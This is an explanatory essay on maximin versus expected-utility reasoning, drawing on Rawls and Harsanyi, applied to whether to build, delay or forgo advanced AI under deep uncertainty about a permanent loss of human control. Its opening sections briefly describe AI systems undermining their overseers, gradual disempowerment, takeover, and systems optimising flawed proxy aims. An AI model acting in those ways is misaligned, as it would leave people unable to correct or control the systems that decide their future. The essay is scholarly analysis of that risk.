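# Maximin or expected utility: choosing under deep uncertainty about a permanent loss of human control

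## The choice and the terms needed to state it

Decision theory studies how to choose when the outcome of each option is uncertain. Two of its best-known rules can lead to different choices when a large gain comes with some chance of disaster. Maximin picks the option whose worst possible outcome is best. The other rule picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of an option's possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. The philosopher John Rawls defended maximin for one important choice, that of the principles on which a society should run, and the economist John Harsanyi defended expected utility for the same choice. They disagreed about justice, but their arguments also bear on any decision that could go permanently wrong for everyone, and advanced artificial intelligence may present such a decision.

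In its simplest form, that decision has three options. People could build a very capable AI system now (one that outperforms humans at most tasks), delay it and use the time for safety work, or forgo it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, call for a global ban on advanced AI. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, answers that a ban leaves people exposed to disease, ageing and the other causes that kill some 170,000 people every day, and to dangers from other technologies. He likens humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether and when to have a risky operation. Forgoing AI can shade into delaying it, since Yudkowsky and Soares, as Bostrom reads them, seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long wait. Bostrom also grants that there may never be a single launch, only a series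 of small advances and deployments, but he assumes one as a simplification because it makes the structure of the choice clearer.

### Losing control for good

The disaster considered here is an irreversible loss of human control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes loss of control as AI systems coming to operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control", whether the systems actively undermine the people overseeing them or people passively cede control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also counts cases in which regaining control would be possible but extremely costly. This difference matters for the choice between maximin and expected utility because, if recovery is possible, one can at least ask what it would cost. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found existing definitions so diverse that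 it proposed its own scale, from "deviation" through "bounded" to "strict" loss of control.

Permanent loss of human control lies at the far end of any such scale. It means that people can no longer steer or correct the systems that decide their future, and cannot regain that power, whether or not they survive. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) counts both deciding what one wants and being able to get it as parts of control. On that view, people would have less control than they thought if systems gave them everything they asked for but had also shaped what they asked for.

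Humanity could permanently lose control, as defined here, without anyone dying. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, uses "disenfranchisement" to mean that humans lack influence over the shape of civilisation, and distinguishes it from extinction. Extinction would plausibly bring disenfranchisement, since extinct people have no influence. Disenfranchisement makes extinction more likely if the systems in charge do not care about human flourishing, because many decisions now rest with people who want humanity to continue. But a disenfranchised humanity could survive for a very long time, perhaps in comfort. According to *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), humans could also lose influence gradually as machines become competitive alternatives to people, without a sudden seizure of power or any coordinated attempt by the machines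 to gain it.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of another irreversible destruction of humanity's long-term prospects. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) takes a similar definition from the philosopher Toby Ord and also cites an older one by Bostrom, which covers all intelligent life originating on Earth. Existential risks need not involve machines; an asteroid could be one. Whether permanent loss of control belongs in the category depends on how bad life under the machines would be. Bales deliberately leaves open whether some forms of disempowerment might even be desirable, and remarks that a cruel dictator's loss of control differs from the loss of democratic control. The position paper on gradual disempowerment does treat permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe, but this is a value judgement that does not follow from the definitions alone.

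### Risk and fundamental uncertainty

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some experts consider a loss of human control implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention given the stakes. It adds that policymakers face a risk whose likelihood, nature and timing remain "unusually ambiguous".

The terms for this problem date from 1921, when the economist Frank Knight separated risk from uncertainty. Under risk, the chooser can list the possible outcomes and give them well-founded probabilities, as a casino can for a roulette wheel. Under fundamental uncertainty, often called Knightian uncertainty, the chooser can still list the outcomes but has no well-founded probabilities for them. (The "risk" in "existential risk" is the everyday word for a danger and doesn't imply known odds.) *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, by the legal scholar Cass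 Sunstein, suggests that AI may be a case of fundamental uncertainty. It also defends the reality of such uncertainty against a standard view in economics, on which people's choices reveal probabilities even if they never state them. For example, a person who would pay 10 to win 100 if some event occurs is acting as if its chance were at least one in ten. The definition says "well-founded" because a person can have betting odds like these without having grounds for them. Much of the later argument is about whether lacking such grounds should affect how one chooses.

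*Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that advanced AI also presents "radical uncertainty", a worse form of ignorance in which people cannot even conceive of all the relevant events, let alone weigh them. Labels vary between writers. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) calls unknown but in principle knowable probabilities "ambiguity" and reserves "uncertainty" for ill-defined settings. It adds that Leonard Savage, a founder of modern expected utility theory, thought it "ridiculous" to apply the theory in such settings. Maximin has trouble there too, because nobody can rank options by their worst outcomes when the worst outcome may be one nobody has thought of.

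### Three options and three states

A small example shows exactly how the rules disagree. It uses the standard setup in decision theory, as described in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025). A decision maker faces a set of options and a set of possible "states of nature", exactly one of which is actual. A welfare function w(c, s) gives the value of choosing option c in state s. The decision maker knows this function and the possible states, but not which state is actual.

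The options are to build the technology now, build it after a delay, or forgo it. In state 1, people keep control even if they build now. In state 2, they keep control if they delay but lose it if they build now. In state 3, they lose control if they build, however long they wait. Utilities run from 0, for permanent loss of control, to 100, for building now and keeping control. Building after a delay and keeping control has a utility of 90, since the benefits come later. Forgoing the technology has a utility of 40, since people keep control but miss the benefits. The last column uses illustrative probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 for the three states.

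| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Worst outcome | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Delay | 90 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 85.5 |
| Forgo | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Dominitz and Manski divide choice under uncertainty into two steps. The first is to discard every dominated option, meaning any option for which some alternative does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. This removes nothing here, because building now is the best option in state 1, delaying in state 2, and forgoing in state 3. The second step is to choose among the remaining options. They argue that there is no uniquely optimal way to do this, only more or less reasonable ones.

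Maximin selects forgoing, whose worst outcome is 40, over the other two options, whose worst outcome is 0. It ignores probabilities, so it would still select forgoing if state 3 had one chance in a million, provided that state 3 stayed on the list. It would also select forgoing if a successful delay were worth 99 instead of 90. If forgoing were unavailable, perhaps because no government could enforce a ban, maximin would rank the other two options equally, since both can end at 0.

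Delay has the highest expected utility, at 0.80 × 90 + 0.15 × 90 = 85.5. Building now has 0.80 × 100 = 80, and forgoing has 40 whatever the probabilities. This ranking does not depend on the exact probabilities. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities of the three states, delay beats forgoing as long as 90(p₁ + p₂) exceeds 40, which means that p₃ is below 5/9, or about 0.56. Delay beats building now as long as p₂ is more than one ninth of p₁. Someone who could not defend a probability of 0.05 for state 3 might still be able to defend "less than a half", which with these payoffs would be enough to rank delay above forgoing. Fundamental uncertainty becomes a problem for this method when there are no good grounds for even rough bounds like these.

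### What the utilities measure

The numbers in the table are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which come from a person's preferences among gambles. The scale runs from 0 for the worst outcome to 100 for the best. An outcome in between has a utility of 40 if the person finds having it for certain exactly as good as a gamble with a 40 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 60 per cent chance of the worst. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that such a scale exists for anyone whose preferences satisfy four axioms, and that the person then always prefers the gamble with the higher expected value on the scale. One of the four, the continuity axiom, guarantees that for any outcome in between, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good.

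Setting the utility of forgoing at 40 therefore makes a strong assumption about the chooser's preferences. It means that the chooser would be indifferent between certainly forgoing advanced AI and a gamble with a 40 per cent chance of full success and a 60 per cent chance of losing control for ever. Many people would reject that gamble outright. Someone who would demand an 88 per cent chance of success should set the utility of forgoing at 88, and expected utility would then favour forgoing too, by 88 to 85.5. Expected utility can therefore recommend caution, as maximin does, because the utilities can reflect the chooser's caution, but it must also take the probabilities into account.

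The scale's zero and unit are conventions. Adding 50 to every number in the table, or doubling them all, would not change which option has the highest expected utility, so 80 is not "twice as good" as 40. Maximin needs only the order of the outcomes from worst to best.

Maximin's verdict in the example also depends on the assumption, implicit in the flat row for forgoing, that forgoing cannot lead to an outcome as bad as permanent loss of control. If Bostrom is right about the hazards of a world without advanced AI, forgoing is itself a gamble. An expected utility maximiser with probabilities for those hazards can average over them to get a single value, which might be 40, whereas maximin depends only on the worst outcome. If one of the hazards could end in something that bad, the worst outcome of forgoing would also be 0, and maximin would rank all three options equally.

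### Not knowing the world and not knowing oneself

Rawls imagined people choosing principles for their society in what he called the original position. They choose behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their identity, talents or place in society, so they cannot tailor the principles to their own advantage. In Harsanyi's version of the veil, the equiprobability model, the chooser has an equal chance of being each person affected.

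The veil hides which person one will be, whereas the example above hides which state of the world is actual. Discussions often merge the two because in both cases a person faces a spread of possible outcomes without knowing which one is coming. To separate them, suppose ten people must choose between two arrangements whose effects they know exactly, without knowing which of the ten they will be. The first gives nine of them a utility of 100 and the tenth 10, and the second gives everybody 60. (The comparison assumes that one scale can serve for all ten, which is itself open to dispute.) The first has the higher average, 91 against 60, but its worst-off person has only 10, so not knowing who one will be matters a great deal to the choice.

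If everyone loses control together, every position in that outcome has a utility of 0, so the average and the worst position are both 0. Because all positions are equally bad, not knowing which person one will be makes no difference to the choice, and the only uncertainty left is about which state is actual.

Uncertainty about which person one will be should also be kept apart from uncertainty about the state of the world because equal chances are easier to stipulate for people. Ten people can be counted, but the number of states depends on how the chooser divides up the possibilities. If the three states in the example each have a probability of one third, delay has the highest expected utility at 60, against 40 for forgoing and about 33 for building now. But state 3 could equally be split into three states according to how people lose control, for example by a sudden takeover, gradual displacement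 or a deliberate handover. With five equally likely states, delay falls to 36 and forgoing becomes the best option, although nothing about the world has changed. An argument for assigning equal chances of being each person therefore does not supply a probability for state 3.

Identity can still matter elsewhere in the table. A successful delay is scored at 90, but its effects would differ greatly between people. An elderly or gravely ill person may die during the wait and miss whatever medicine the system would have made possible, while a healthy child may lose very little. Some disasters would also affect people unequally. Bales mentions the possibility that a group of humans uses AI to seize power over everyone else, but sets it aside as a separate danger. A few humans would still be in control in that case, and a person behind the veil would have good reason to ask whether they might be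 one of them.

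## Rawls's argument for choosing by the worst outcome

People in the original position choose between whole sets of principles, and Rawls thinks they would choose his two principles of justice. The first guarantees everybody the same basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience and the vote. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if everyone has a fair chance at the better positions and the worst-off benefit as much as possible. The main rival is the principle of average utility, under which a society should maximize average well-being. That principle might allow a society to restrict the liberties of a few people if everyone else gained enough, and a person behind the veil could be one of those few.

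Rawls (1999), in the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, observes that people would choose his two principles if an enemy were going to assign them their places in society. Maximin suits that choice because the enemy would always pick the worst place. But the parties (Rawls's name for the people in the original position) have no such enemy, and he says that they should not reason from false premises. He also grants that maximin is "not, in general, a suitable guide for choices under uncertainty". When Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, attacked maximin as a general rule, Rawls replied that they had never disagreed on this point. He argues that maximin is reasonable under special conditions, and that the original position meets them.

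### Three conditions

Rawls borrows the conditions for using maximin from the economist William Fellner. One is that the chooser has no sound basis for probabilities. Maximin ignores probabilities, so the chooser needs a good reason to distrust any estimate of them. The parties do not know what kind of society they will live in, and Rawls adds that they can hardly list the possibilities. He requires a probability to rest on knowledge of particular facts, and refuses to infer equal chances from ignorance alone. His later example is Germany between 1870 and 1945, which had the economy, technology and educated citizens that a democracy needs but lacked the political will. Someone who knows only that conditions favour democracy therefore has little basis for saying how probable it is.

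*Arguments Against Utilitarianism* (2024), a set of course notes from Pomona College, makes this condition more precise. According to the notes, the parties know that they are as likely to be one person as any other. They cannot know how likely they are to be in a particular circumstance, such as slavery, because they do not know how many slaves there would be. On this reading, their ignorance is mostly about the state of the world, and much less about which person they will be.

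Rawls also requires that maximin guarantee a satisfactory minimum, an outcome good enough that the chooser cares very little about gaining more. In the original position, this minimum is the life of the worst-off people in a society that follows the two principles, with their liberties intact. Some readers took Rawls to mean a natural subsistence level below which utility falls steeply towards minus infinity. He later said that he never meant this and should have said so in the book.

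The remaining condition is that the other options could lead to outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept. Rawls mentions the old charge that the utility principle could justify slavery, or at least serious violations of liberty, though he does not try to prove it. He later relied on a less extreme case, in which a large majority benefits from limiting the religious freedom of a small, weak minority.

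### What each condition contributes

Rawls illustrates maximin with a table of gains and losses in hundreds of dollars.

| Decision | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −7 | 8 | 12 | −7 |
| Second | −8 | 7 | 14 | −8 |
| Third | 5 | 6 | 8 | 5 |

Maximin selects the third decision, which guarantees a gain of at least 500 dollars. The table alone does not show that this is wise. If the three circumstances had chances of 5, 15 and 80 per cent, the second decision would bring in 1,185 dollars on average and the third only 755. A person who can afford to lose 800 dollars might well prefer the second. A person who needs 500 dollars for an operation, and has little use for more, should take the third. Rawls (1971), in the first edition of *A Theory of Justice*, stresses that the entries are sums of money and not utilities, because the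 parties do not know their own conception of a good life and so cannot work out their utilities in the ordinary way. The table therefore does not show how much the minimum would satisfy the chooser or how bad the losses would be.

A table of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities already includes those facts. In the three-option example, someone who found forgoing the technology fully satisfactory would give it much more than 40, say 95. If they give a successful delay 99 and losing control still 0, delay has the higher expected utility only if 99(1 − p₃) exceeds 95, where p₃ is the probability of losing control despite the delay. That requires p₃ to be below about 4 per cent, compared with about 56 per cent under the original numbers.

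More generally, if the guaranteed minimum has utility m, success has utility g and disaster has 0, the gamble is worth taking only when the probability of disaster is below 1 − m/g. A satisfactory minimum lowers this limit because it brings m close to g. A worse disaster also lowers it, because m and g are then both far above 0 relative to the gap between them. With a limit of 4 per cent, a chooser who thinks that p₃ is 5 per cent will forgo the technology by either rule, and one who thinks that it is 1 per cent will delay if they maximise expected utility. The lack of sound probabilities matters most when someone cannot tell whether p₃ is 1 or 10 per cent, because they then do not know which side of the limit they are on.

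If sound probabilities are available, Rawls's other two conditions, a satisfactory minimum and an unacceptable alternative, still justify a great deal of caution, but they no longer justify ignoring a disaster's probability. Rawls later gave the lack of probabilities a fairly minor role, though he did not drop it altogether. He thought maximin could still be sensible if this condition held only in part, provided the alternatives were intolerable and the minimum reasonably satisfactory.

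Without a satisfactory minimum, the case for maximin is much weaker. Rawls himself gives an example that shows this. One option yields 0 or n, and the other yields 1/n or 1. When n is 2, it may be reasonable to prefer a guarantee of at least a half to a chance of 2. When n is 1,000, maximin still selects the second option, giving up a chance of 1,000 for a guarantee of at least a thousandth. Rawls accepts that this choice becomes irrational at some point as n grows. He replies that such choices cannot arise between real social institutions, because his other principles restrict what is possible. Even if that reply works for social justice, it does not help anyone who wants to use maximin elsewhere.

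If the worst outcomes of the other options are tolerable, the chooser has no special reason to choose by the worst outcome. For example, a family choosing a holiday can risk some rain.

Econlib's *Egalitarianism as Prudence* objects that Rawls invokes complex solutions to problems he has already assumed away. If the chooser cannot accept anything worse than the minimum and gains nothing from anything better, they should take the minimum whatever the probabilities are, and need no special rule to do so. In the formula, m equals g and the limit is zero, so the gamble can never be better than the minimum and may be worse. The objection is correct when the conditions hold completely, but Rawls claims only that they hold to a high degree, which leaves something to be gained by gambling. Maximin can then matter, but only where the gain is small, the loss is enormous and nobody can say whether the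 probability of loss is above or below the limit.

### A choice made once

Rawls describes the parties' agreement on principles as "final and made in perpetuity", with no second chance. He uses this permanence against an argument by the economist Francis Edgeworth, who held that self-interested people would accept utility as a standard for policy because each person's gains and losses would even out over many decisions. Rawls answers that they even out only if the decisions are numerous, small and roughly independent, and if their benefits fall on different people more or less at random. A country that abolishes its tariffs on imported food may make food cheaper for industrial workers while permanently weakening its landowners, and later decisions may not make up for the landowners' loss. The choice of a society's basic principles has even larger and more lasting effects.

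Finality undermines Edgeworth's argument, but the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern apply to a single gamble, so anyone who accepts them should maximise expected utility even in a choice they will make only once. Finality can still favour caution, because it rules out trying something risky and changing course if it goes badly. It can also make the worst outcome worse, since people must live with it for the rest of their lives.

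The agreement also binds people who have no part in it. Rawls says that the parties want their choice to seem responsible to their descendants, and that people are more reluctant to take great risks for their descendants than for themselves. He allows such risks only if they are unavoidable, or if objective information suggests gains so large that their descendants would think it irresponsible to have refused. On this account, a duty to descendants is a reason for caution, but it can also be a reason to accept the risks of a technology if there is good evidence that it would benefit later generations enough.

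### The strains of commitment

People who make an agreement in good faith must intend to keep it and have reason to think they can, whereas someone making a private gamble can plan to back out if they lose. Rawls calls the difficulty of keeping an agreement the strains of commitment, and insists that the parties must be able to honour theirs even if the worst happens.

Each party therefore has to imagine the worst position that a set of principles allows and ask whether they could accept those principles while living in it. Under average utility, they might have to give up their freedom for life because other people gained more from the loss. Rawls doubts that anyone could be sure of accepting this willingly, so nobody can sincerely promise to. Under his two principles, nobody has to give up basic liberties so that others can gain more. Since these principles are available and the parties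 can sincerely agree to them, the parties should choose them.

Rawls later described two ways people fail to keep such a commitment. Some become bitter and are ready to resist their society violently. Others do not rebel, but they withdraw from public life, grow cynical and do not accept their society's principles as their own. They cannot claim they agreed in ignorance, because the parties knew this might happen. The two principles can also demand sacrifices, for instance from people who had profited from unjust institutions, but Rawls argues that those people could not have kept their positions anyway.

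The notes from Pomona College argue that the argument from commitment reduces to the earlier point that a utilitarian society is too risky, since people would find it intolerable only if they lost badly. But the two arguments treat small probabilities differently. A person might think a one-in-a-million chance of slavery worth taking and still be unable to promise sincerely that they would accept being a slave. If the argument from commitment works, it can rule out a risk however improbable it is. The argument from a satisfactory minimum and an unacceptable alternative can do this only if there is nothing at all to gain by taking the risk.

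It does this by setting a very demanding standard for sincerity. People often make sincere promises without being sure they could keep them in every foreseeable case. A volunteer soldier may mean his oath while knowing that he might run away under fire. Rawls could plausibly reply that principles for a whole life call for more assurance than an oath of service, but a promise that people will very probably be able to keep does not seem insincere. The argument also requires a safer alternative. Rawls accepts that if every option carried similar risks, the parties would have to set the strains of commitment aside.

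### Is this only risk aversion?

Rawls imagines a slaveholder who tells his slaves that slavery maximises average happiness, and that he would have chosen the principle of average utility in the original position even at the risk of becoming a slave himself. Rawls thinks that this argument has the right form. The slaves can't rebut it by saying that the slaveholder never actually took the risk, since the original position is hypothetical for everybody. They have to show that the parties in the original position would reject his principle. If the parties rejected it only because they were timid, a bolder slaveholder could still reply that he would have accepted the risk.

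Rawls therefore puts attitudes to risk behind the veil too. The parties do not know whether they are unusually cautious or unusually daring, and he has to show that his principles are rational for anyone with a normal aversion to uncertainty. In a reply to two critics, Rawls (1974) presents risk aversion "as a consequence, not as an assumption". Mandle (2015), in *Maximin rule of choice*, makes the same point and quotes Rawls as saying that simply stipulating risk aversion "would indeed have been no argument at all". In Rawls's later account, the parties are cautious because they act as trustees for people with non-negotiable interests. A trustee who risked the religious freedom of a possible minority, in the hope of representing someone in the majority, would not understand what religious conviction is.

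Critics reply that maximin amounts to infinite risk aversion. In a common economic model, a person with risk aversion r (other than 1) finds a gamble just as good as a certain income of (p₁x₁¹⁻ʳ + p₂x₂¹⁻ʳ + …) raised to the power 1/(1 − r), where x₁, x₂, … are the possible incomes and p₁, p₂, … are their probabilities. A gamble with a 90% chance of an income of 100 and a 10% chance of 10 is worth its average, 91, to a person who does not mind risk (r = 0). Its value falls to about 53 at r = 2, about 18 at r = 5 and about 13 at r = 10, and it approaches 10, the worst outcome, as r grows without limit.

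A person need not be infinitely averse to risk to make a cautious choice. With the same numbers, someone with r = 2 would already prefer a certain 60 to the gamble, as maximin recommends. Rawls similarly accepts that reasonable risk aversion in the original position might be so great that the principle of average utility would, for practical purposes, come close to his own principle for dividing economic benefits.

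The economists Howe and Roemer made this criticism with a model in which any group may leave society and enter a new lottery for places. If people did not mind risk, those with below-average incomes would leave, because their expected income from the lottery would be the average. A society governed by Rawls's principles is stable in the model only if people are extremely averse to risk. Rawls replied that people whose fundamental interests are already secure have no reason to risk them again.

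The critics are right about how the parties behave, at least if they follow maximin strictly, but I think Rawls explains the behaviour better. He was later willing to describe the parties by a utility curve that is nearly flat above the satisfactory minimum and falls steeply below it. The curve reflects which interests they think most important, and a person of ordinary temperament could have it. But if the curve is finite, however steep, and there is something to gain, the parties will accept a small enough probability of disaster. To refuse every such gamble, they must be unwilling to trade their basic liberties for anything else, which violates the continuity axiom. They are then infinitely averse to losing those liberties, though they may still gamble with money.

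Real societies expose basic liberties to some risk, since any state with criminal courts will occasionally imprison an innocent person. Rawls can reply that courts protect other liberties, the only purpose for which he allows people to limit a liberty. But people designing courts still have to consider how often the courts will convict the innocent and how often they will fail to protect victims, so probabilities matter even among interests that nobody would trade for money. Rawls's argument supports giving great weight to some losses more clearly than it supports ignoring how likely they are. He says that if a defender of average utility denies that any interests are non-negotiable, the discussion has reached an impasse.

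### Maximin and the difference principle

Rawls's difference principle requires inequalities to benefit the worst-off. Economists also called it the maximin criterion, which encouraged people to confuse it with the maximin rule for choice. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) calls them "two very different things" and says his reasons for the criterion are completely independent of the rule.

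Maximin compares options whose outcomes are uncertain, while the difference principle compares distributions, even if everyone knows what each person will get. Suppose a society with two equally large groups can choose among three distributions of income: 50 for each group, 60 for the poorer and 80 for the richer, or 55 for the poorer and 120 for the richer. The third has the highest average, but the difference principle selects the second because it gives the poorer group the most. A person who followed maximin without knowing which group they would belong to would also select the second, but because the least they could receive is highest there.

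Rawls later defended the difference principle by appealing to reciprocity, which does not involve uncertainty. If two groups start with equal incomes of 50, both gain by moving to 60 and 80. Moving from there to 55 and 120 would make the richer group better off at the poorer group's expense.

In the same later work, Rawls divides the case for his principles into two comparisons. He first compares the two principles together with average utility, and uses the conditions for maximin mainly to defend the basic liberties. He then compares the difference principle, without relying on maximin, with a mixed principle that secures the same liberties and fair opportunities, guarantees a social minimum, and maximises average utility beyond that. Once everyone has their liberties and a decent minimum, a lower income is much less likely to be intolerable, so the case for looking only at the worst outcome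 is weaker. Rawls considers the first comparison quite conclusive and the second less so. Gustafsson, in *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance*, rejects Rawls's conclusion about the difference principle. Even if Gustafsson is right, people behind the veil could still have good reason to insist on equal liberties.

People can likewise accept one of these rules for AI without accepting the other. Someone might want the difference principle to govern how people share the wealth from AI, but use expected utility to decide whether to build AI. Someone else might oppose building it on maximin grounds and have no view about how to share the wealth.

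### Human control behind the veil

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, then at the AI company DeepMind, argues that the main task in choosing values for AI systems is to find fair principles that people can endorse despite deep moral disagreement, not to identify the true moral theory. One way to look for such principles is to ask what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance. Gabriel tentatively suggests that they would want opportunities for human control of AI.

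Rawls's description of free persons supports this suggestion. He says they see themselves as able to revise their final ends, and that they give priority to protecting this freedom. The parties do not know their own values, and those values may change even after they learn them. A system that acts on fixed aims and that nobody can correct may permanently serve some people's values and obstruct everyone else's. The parties have good reason to avoid that whether or not they accept maximin.

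They may also make mistakes in specifying a system's aims. Gabriel notes that systems often optimise a substitute for what people want, and that even an almost correct substitute could lead to disaster. He quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that people should be very sure of the purpose they give a machine if they cannot interfere with it effectively. Human control makes such mistakes less harmful because people can correct them. An expected utility maximiser would also value that control, so Gabriel's suggestion does not depend on the most disputed part of Rawls's argument.

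Rawls's argument from the strains of commitment may give maximin some further support. People could hardly promise in good faith to accept whatever a system did to them for the rest of their lives. But Rawls designed the argument for a society that depends on its members' willing cooperation. If machines no longer needed human cooperation, people's resentment would not make the arrangement unstable, and if humans were extinct, no one would be left to keep the agreement. The argument would still count against consenting to such an arrangement beforehand.

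Wanting opportunities for control is a much weaker position than refusing to build advanced AI. It allows building such AI immediately if people can keep the system correctable, and it doesn't settle how much benefit they should give up for a little more control. The parties would also care about who exercises the control, because a person who might turn out to be anyone has little reason to welcome human control of AI if only a few people have it.

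## Harsanyi's argument from an equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi gives the people behind the veil an equal chance of being anyone, whereas Rawls does not allow them such probabilities. With these odds, a chooser who maximises expected utility picks the arrangement with the highest average utility. Rawls expected his parties to reject the principle of maximising average utility. Harsanyi points out that he used the idea of such a choice before Rawls first did in 1957, though he did not call it the original position.

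Harsanyi used the idea of an equal chance of being anyone to separate moral judgements from personal preferences. A rich man who prefers capitalism because he would be at best a minor official under socialism is expressing a personal preference. On Harsanyi's account, he makes a moral judgement if he compares the two systems as though he had the same chance of being in any citizen's position in either. Most people know their own position fairly well, so disregarding it takes effort.

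### From a gamble over people to average utility

Mongin and Pivato note in *Social evaluation under risk and uncertainty* (2018) that Harsanyi's 1953 paper sketches the result in only a few lines. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk supply the missing steps in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (2025).

Suppose n people live under a social arrangement A. Let (A, i) stand for being person i in A, with that person's tastes and character as well as their income, health and so on. An extended preference is a preference between being one person in one situation and being another person in another. Harsanyi imagines an impartial observer who has extended preferences, including over gambles such as a coin toss between being a contented shepherd and being an anxious millionaire. Rawls's parties know general facts about psychology, economics and biology, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of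 Philosophy's *Original Position*. Harsanyi's observer also knows what each arrangement would do to each person and what each person wants.

The observer's preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The observer can compare any two gambles (completeness), and anyone who ranks a first gamble above a second and the second above a third must rank the first above the third (transitivity). If one gamble is better than another, it remains better when the observer mixes the same chance of some further outcome into both (independence). The last axiom is continuity. It follows that there is a utility scale V on which the observer always prefers the gamble with the higher expected value. Living in A with an equal chance of being anyone is a gamble with a 1/n chance of each of (A, 1), (A, 2) and so on up to (A, n), so its value is

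W(A) = [V(A, 1) + V(A, 2) + … + V(A, n)] / n.

So far, this is an average of only the observer's own utilities. An observer who hates opera might give a low score to any life with a lot of opera in it, even the life of someone who loves it. Harsanyi therefore requires the observer to take on each person's preferences along with their place. If Ann prefers one gamble to another, an observer who is certain of being Ann must prefer it too. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call this the Principle of Acceptance.

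It follows that the observer's scale for lives as person i ranks all gambles as i's own scale uᵢ does. Two von Neumann–Morgenstern scales that rank all gambles the same way can differ only in their zero and their unit, so V(A, i) = aᵢuᵢ(A) + bᵢ, where aᵢ is positive. W(A) is therefore the average of people's own utilities once the observer has put them on a common scale. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk find nothing like the Principle of Acceptance in the 1953 paper. Harsanyi mentioned the principle briefly in a footnote in 1955 and stated it precisely only in 1977. The economist William Vickrey had published a similar theorem without this principle in 1945, and Mongin has argued that Vickrey's theorem therefore has no ethical significance.

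An example with two people shows why utilities need a common scale. Ann and Bob live in a village that can afford a swimming pool, a library, or a small version of both. On her own scale, Ann's utilities are 100 for the pool, 70 for the small version of both and 0 for the library. On his, Bob's are 100 for the library, 40 for the small version of both and 0 for the pool. The small version has the highest average, at 55 against 50 for each of the others. But the two scales are not comparable, because each runs from 0 to 100 however much or little the person cares about the decision.

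The observer has to imagine being each of them. Suppose Ann is happy whatever the village builds, so being Ann has a value of 60 with the library and 80 with the pool. Bob is lonely and cares most about books, so being Bob has a value of 70 with the library and 10 with the pool.

| Option | Being Ann | Being Bob | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool | 80 | 10 | 45 |
| Library | 60 | 70 | 65 |
| Small version of both | 74 | 34 | 54 |

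Ann's utilities are now 60 + 0.2u and Bob's are 10 + 0.6u, and the library now has the highest average. The constants, 60 and 10, add 35 to every option's average, so they do not affect the ranking. The ranking changed because the multipliers make a change from worst to best count three times as much for Bob as for Ann.

Rawls doubts that such comparisons between people are valid. Harsanyi replies that everybody makes them constantly, for instance when deciding which friend most needs their time. He also argues that they have a definite meaning, because the same basic psychological laws govern everyone's preferences. Anyone with Bob's biology and life history would have Bob's preferences, so a person who compares their own utility with Bob's is comparing two conditions they might have been in. People often know too little to make the comparison accurately, but Harsanyi thinks this is true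 of many judgements they have to make anyway. He separately assumes that the utilities measure how much things matter to people.

### Adding uncertainty about the world

The same axioms apply if the observer does not know which state of the world is actual. If state s has probability pₛ, and the same n people exist in every state, the value of option c is

W(c) = the sum over all states s of pₛ × [V(c, s, 1) + … + V(c, s, n)] / n,

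where V(c, s, i) is the value of being person i if people choose c and s is actual. In words, the observer multiplies the average utility in each state by that state's probability and adds up the results.

Suppose the utilities in the example of building, delaying or forgoing a technology are averages for two people, a gravely ill woman and a healthy young man. Building now and keeping control gives each of them 100, and losing control gives each of them 0. A successful delay gives her 82, since she may not live to benefit from it, and gives him 98. Forgoing gives her 30 and him 50. The averages are still 90 for a successful delay and 40 for forgoing. With the same probabilities for the three states, the expected utilities are as follows.

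| Option | Ill woman | Young man | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Delay | 77.9 | 93.1 | 85.5 |
| Forgo | 30 | 50 | 40 |

The woman would rather build now and the young man would rather wait. The observer prefers to wait, because the woman loses about 2 from the delay and the young man gains about 13. The observer can average over people within each state and then over states, or work out each person's expected utility and then average those. Both methods give the same answer, but only if the same probabilities apply to everyone. If the woman and the young man disagree about how likely people are to lose control, averaging their own expected utilities may give a different answer from the observer's.

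### A sum of utilities without a veil

In his 1955 paper, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi first concedes that the old idea of welfare as a simple sum of utilities had not survived criticism from economists in the tradition of Vilfredo Pareto. He then derives a sum in a different way, through the aggregation theorem, which needs neither a veil nor an observer. The theorem assumes that individual and social evaluations of gambles both obey the expected-utility axioms, and that two gambles are equally good for society if they are equally good for everyone in it. Suppose one coin toss decides whether Ann and Bob both win a prize or neither does, and another decides which of them wins. Ann has half a chance of a prize in either toss, and so does Bob, so the two tosses are equally good for each of them and therefore for society. If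 society's utility is 0 when neither wins, its utility when both win must equal the sum of its utilities when only Ann wins and when only Bob wins. The same reasoning, extended to all outcomes, gives a weighted sum of individual utilities. In Harsanyi's original version, the weights need not be positive. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk make them positive by also assuming that a gamble is better for society if it is better for someone and worse for nobody, and they need a separate principle of impartiality to put everyone's utility on the same scale.

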